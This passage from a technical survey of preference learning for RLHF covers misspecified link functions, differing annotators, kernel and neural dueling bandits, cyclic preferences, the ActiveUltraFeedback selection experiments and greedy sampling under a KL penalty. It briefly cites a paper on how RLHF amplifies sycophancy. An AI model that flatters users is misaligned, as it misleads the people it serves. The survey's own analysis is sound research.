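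In the example with three answers, the set would become empty after roughly 110 comparisons if the forecaster just tracked each pair's win rate. A set that keeps every θ whose likelihood is close enough to that of θ̂ always contains θ̂, so it can never show that the model is wrong by becoming empty.

### A different link between rewards and choices

Suppose annotators guess at random 10% of the time and otherwise follow the Bradley-Terry model. The better option then wins with probability 0.05 + 0.9σ(x), where x is the true gap. If the learner fits the sigmoid to a single pair, it estimates a gap of 1 as 0.89 and a gap of 4 as 2.65. The interval is biased towards zero, especially for large gaps, and it again shrinks around the wrong value because the answers don't have the mean that the proof assumes. If the learner knows the guessing rate, it can use the correct curve in the likelihood ratio,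 which is a martingale for any known link.

When the link is unknown, the sign of a preference is easier to recover than its size. *Sign-SZPO* (2025) presents a reinforcement learning method that uses only the estimated sign of the difference between two policies' values. In its experiments, the method was robust to a wrong link, while methods that fitted a reward model learned the wrong reward. Kallus (2025) allows an unrestricted link in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* and proves that the learned policy converges. This guarantee is for the policy, so it doesn't provide an interval for a reward gap.

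Another approach is to estimate the link along with the scores, as *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (2026) does with an increasing, piecewise linear curve. This can improve predictions, but stretching the curve and the scores by the same factor leaves every probability unchanged, so a reward gap of a given size no longer corresponds to a fixed preference probability.

The sign of a fitted reward difference is reliable only when the learner fits each pair separately. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives an example with four responses in two groups, with preferences that no rewards could produce through the sigmoid. The log-odds between the groups favour the first group, but the Bradley-Terry fit gives that group the lower average reward.

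### Annotators who differ

The usual model assumes that all annotators have the same θ*. Liu and colleagues review models that relax this assumption. The simplest gives annotator j a consistency parameter β_j and replaces the logit z·θ* with β_j z·θ*. A learner that knows β_j can multiply z by it, and the linear theory applies again. Ignoring β_j makes large reward gaps look too small, for the same reason that guessing does.

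Disagreement about values raises a harder problem. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer a to b with a logit of 1, and the other 40% prefer b with a logit of 3. Option a wins 46% of the comparisons, so the fitted model ranks b higher although most annotators prefer a, and more data won't change this. Liu and colleagues argue that someone has to decide whether the target is an average reward, a subgroup's reward or a personal one.

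Rewards that differ between annotators can fit into the linear theory. In one model that Liu and colleagues describe, the reward is vᵀΘφ(a), where v describes the annotator and Θ is an unknown matrix. This reward is linear in the entries of Θ, so the earlier confidence sets apply, with the products of the entries of v and z as features. The model has more weights to estimate, since five annotator characteristics and ten features require 50. The description v must also capture all the relevant differences between annotators.

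Answers from one annotator are also correlated, because earlier answers reveal that person's taste, so the noise no longer has mean zero given the past answers. Suppose each annotator is equally likely to be someone who prefers the first option 30% of the time or someone who prefers it 70% of the time, so the population is evenly split. If ten annotators judge the pair ten times each, a textbook 95% interval for the population's win rate has about 79% coverage. With 100 answers each, coverage falls to about 35%. The self-normalised bound is wide enough at first to hold despite the correlation, but with 100 answers each it holds only about 62% of the time.

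The learner can fix this by counting annotators instead of answers. If each annotator gives m answers about a pair, the learner can treat their sum as one observation with R = m/2. The bound then depends on the number of annotators, so asking the same ten people more often can't make the interval arbitrarily narrow.

### Kernels and neural networks

A kernel k(a, b) is the inner product of two options' feature vectors, which may be infinitely long. In 2024, Pásztor, Kassraie and Krause, in *Bandits with Preference Feedback*, extended the confidence sequences to kernels by noting that the inner product of two feature differences, a − b and a′ − b′, is

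k(a, a′) + k(b, b′) − k(a, b′) − k(b, a′).

Instead of assuming linearity, Pásztor and colleagues assume that the reward belongs to a kernel's function space and that its norm, which measures how rapidly it varies, is at most a known B. They keep the sigmoid and the single reward function. The learner can therefore fit a nonlinear reward without writing down any features, and the confidence intervals cover the preference probability of every pair at every round. Their printed κ covers logits only up to B, but a logit is the difference between two rewards and can reach 2B. For B = 2, using the full range raises κ from 9.5 to 57.

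A suitable kernel would fit the three answers in the length example, but its flexibility makes the log-determinant grow faster. For Matérn kernels with smoothness parameter ν, the log-determinant can grow like T^(d/(2ν+d)), where d is now the number of inputs. The interval width is proportional to the log-determinant divided by √T, so the guarantee improves with data only if ν exceeds d/2. One experiment represents each restaurant by 32 numbers, which would require ν above 16, but commonly used Matérn kernels have ν of 2.5 or less.

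Assuming linearity hurt performance in the experiments. On the Ackley function, which has many local peaks, a linear method's total loss kept growing in proportion to the number of rounds, while the kernel method had the lowest loss of the methods tested. These experiments measured how well the methods chose options, not coverage.

*Active Human Feedback Collection via Neural Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Verma, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses a neural network instead. Its method, Neural-ADB, selects the prompt with the widest interval and compares the response with the highest predicted reward to a second response, chosen by an upper confidence bound or a random draw. The intervals use the gradient of the network's output at its random initial weights as features, so the features never change. An "effective dimension", again a log-determinant, replaces the number of features.

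The theory holds only for networks so wide that training barely moves them from this fixed-feature approximation. The error term contains T^(4/3) divided by the sixth root of the width. For T = 1,000 comparisons, this ratio falls to 1 at a width of about 10²⁴, but the experiments use a width of 50 and an interval multiplier of 1 instead of the proven value. Neural-ADB beat its competitors on worst-prompt loss for two of three synthetic functions, but this is little evidence of how well its intervals cover the true values.

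Its proof also has a gap, because Verma and colleagues bound the smallest eigenvalue of the design matrix from below but assume only an upper bound on the average of z zᵀ. If every question has z = (1, 0), their formula gives a norm for (0, 1) that shrinks like 1/√T, but the actual norm never changes. Selecting the prompt by width doesn't fix this, because the learner may then compare a different pair of responses to that prompt.

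### Preferences with cycles

Suppose annotators prefer a to b, b to c and c to a, each 73% of the time. No reward function can produce this cycle. If the learner compares the three pairs equally often, the Bradley-Terry fit gives all three options the same reward, and the intervals shrink around zero.

*Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) defines such scores as the least-squares fit to the log-odds of all pairs, which gives them a clear meaning whether or not the model holds. Because every pair counts equally, the target no longer depends on how often annotators see each pair. But in the cycle the scores are still all equal, so they can't predict any of the three preferences.

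The generalised bilinear preference model can. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, set

P(a beats b) = μ(φ(a)ᵀ Θ φ(b)),

where μ is a known link, such as the sigmoid, and Θ is skew-symmetric, meaning that Θᵀ = −Θ. Swapping a and b then reverses the sign of the logit, as it should. To get the cycle, place three feature vectors of length 1 at angles of 0°, 120° and 240°, and give Θ the entries 0 and 1.155 in its first row and −1.155 and 0 in its second. Each option then beats the next with a logit of 1. If the features include a constant, the ordinary linear reward is a special case.

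The logit is linear in the entries of Θ, so the likelihood sets from the earlier sections still apply, with the products of the two feature vectors' entries in place of z. But Θ has d(d − 1)/2 free entries, which is 45 for ten features and about 8.4 million for 4,096.

The model drops transitivity but keeps most of the other assumptions. The learner must know the features, the link function and a bound on the size of Θ. To bound the total loss, Lee, Hong and colleagues also assume access to a sampling policy whose responses cover every feature direction. Their fastest bound is proportional to d⁴/C, where d is the number of features and C measures this coverage. Since C is at most 1/d, the factor is at least 100,000 for ten features.

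### Learned uncertainty in ActiveUltraFeedback

Work on large models usually replaces the ellipsoid with a learned measure of uncertainty. In *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026), 30 language models answer each prompt, and the learner chooses two of the answers for comparison. A frozen 4-billion-parameter reward model supplies the features. An ensemble of small networks, each starting from different random weights, turns the features into rewards. The ensemble's mean is the estimate, and the bounds are the mean plus or minus β standard deviations.

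The upper bound on the probability that a beats b is σ(upper bound for a − lower bound for b), and the lower bound is σ(lower bound for a − upper bound for b). This adds the uncertainties of the two rewards even when they cancel in the difference. If two answers are almost identical, the networks may all predict nearly the same difference in reward but very different rewards, and the interval will be wide anyway. Using the standard deviation of the difference across the ensemble would avoid this.

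Melikidze and colleagues compared nine selection rules on about 60,000 prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset. A large language model, Qwen 3 235B, judged the answers on a scale from 1 to 5. On each resulting dataset, they fine-tuned a language model with DPO and separately trained a reward model. The last two columns show the gain over the starting model on four language benchmarks and on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models.

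| Rule | Pair selected | Judge's score gap | Gain, fine-tuned model | Gain, reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | any two answers | 0.96 | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| UltraFeedback | best of four random answers, and one of the others | 0.94 | 0.036 | 0.287 |
| MaxMin | the judge's best and worst answers | 3.32 | 0.111 | 0.318 |
| DeltaQwen | a large and a small Qwen model's answers | 1.63 | 0.137 | 0.100 |
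| InfoMax | widest probability interval | 0.51 | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| DTS | two answers that look best in random draws | 0.27 | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| MaxMinLCB | best worst-case answer, and its toughest rival | 0.18 | 0.016 | 0.230 |
| DRTS | best and worst answers in random draws | 2.78 | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | largest advantage that the bounds allow | 2.59 | 0.120 | 0.339 |

With 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons chosen by either of the new rules, DRTS and DeltaUCB, the fine-tuned model beat models trained on 60,000 comparisons chosen by random selection, the UltraFeedback rule or the three older active rules. The claim that one-sixth of the labels is enough is based on this result. Reward models needed about 40,000 comparisons to match training on the full original dataset.

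DRTS and DeltaUCB also did well with prompts from two other collections, Skywork and Tulu 3, and with a mix of Skywork and UltraFeedback. But reward models trained on the original Skywork and mixed datasets were still better.

Active selection that targeted the best answers or the widest intervals didn't help. InfoMax, DTS and MaxMinLCB all did worse than random selection for fine-tuning, and DTS and MaxMinLCB also did worse for reward models. DTS and MaxMinLCB paired excellent answers with other excellent answers. InfoMax mostly chose answers from small, older models, whose quality varied unpredictably.

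The good results probably come from large quality gaps more than from the uncertainty estimates. MaxMin doesn't use the ensemble and does nearly as well as DRTS, while DeltaQwen needs no labels and has the best fine-tuning score. DPO may benefit from clear examples that add little to the accuracy of a reward estimate, so these results are consistent with the earlier finding that close comparisons are the most informative about θ*.

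The advantage for reward models is also doubtful. When Melikidze and colleagues repeated the pipeline with five random seeds, DRTS gained 0.277 on average and DeltaUCB gained 0.282, about the same as random selection in the table. The fine-tuning gains fell too, to 0.114 and 0.101, but stayed well above random selection.

None of these results demonstrates coverage. No theorem bounds an ensemble's error by its spread, β is tuned, and the benchmarks test the trained models rather than the intervals. The judge had already scored every answer, so a simple check would have been to count how often it preferred an answer that the interval had ruled out as the worse one.

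### When greedy sampling is enough

For some goals, the learner may not need a confidence set to explore. RLHF usually maximises the expected reward minus 1/η times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from a reference policy π₀, typically the model before preference training. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves that for this objective the learner can just use its current reward estimate. In each round it draws one response from the policy that is best under the estimated reward and another from π₀, asks for a comparison, and refits. The total loss after T rounds grows only like log T.

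The proof relies on the form of the optimal policy, which chooses response a with probability proportional to π₀(a) exp(ηR(a)), where R is the reward. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, this probability is between e^(−η) and e^η times π₀(a). A few unlucky answers therefore can't make the learner stop sampling a response, as they might with an ordinary greedy learner.

The penalty also limits the loss from small errors. Suppose π₀ picks each of two responses half the time, and the estimated reward gap is off by e. The policy then loses at most ηe²/8, which is 0.005 for η = 1 and e = 0.2. Without the penalty, the policy would always pick the response with the higher estimate and could lose up to 0.2 from the same error.

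The guarantee weakens quickly as the penalty 1/η gets smaller, because the bound contains e^η, which is about 22,000 when 1/η = 0.1. The guarantee also requires the learner's class of reward functions to contain the true one, so greedy sampling doesn't solve the problem of a wrong model. In simulations with η = 1 and six possible responses, Wu and colleagues found that greedy sampling and methods with a confidence bonus learned at similar rates, though greedy sampling had a slightly higher total loss.

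Lee, Hong and colleagues show that any strongly convex penalty, not just KL, makes the loss quadratic in the estimation error, which gives a total loss of order (log T)² for greedy sampling. But other penalties don't keep the policy within a fixed factor of π₀, so their algorithm draws the second response from a policy that they assume covers every feature direction. The learner no longer needs confidence bounds because it is given a policy that already explores enough.

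These results don't extend to learning the reward accurately on every pair, because the loss weights each error by how often the pair occurs under the policy. If π₀ produces a response once in a million samples and η = 1, the optimal policy produces it fewer than three times in a million, so even a large error in its learned reward adds almost nothing to the loss. Prompts also arrive at random, so the one unusual prompt among 1,000 in the earlier example may not appear for a long time. A developer who later weakens the penalty, or uses the reward model to rank responses from another system, will depend on the rewards for these rare prompts and responses.
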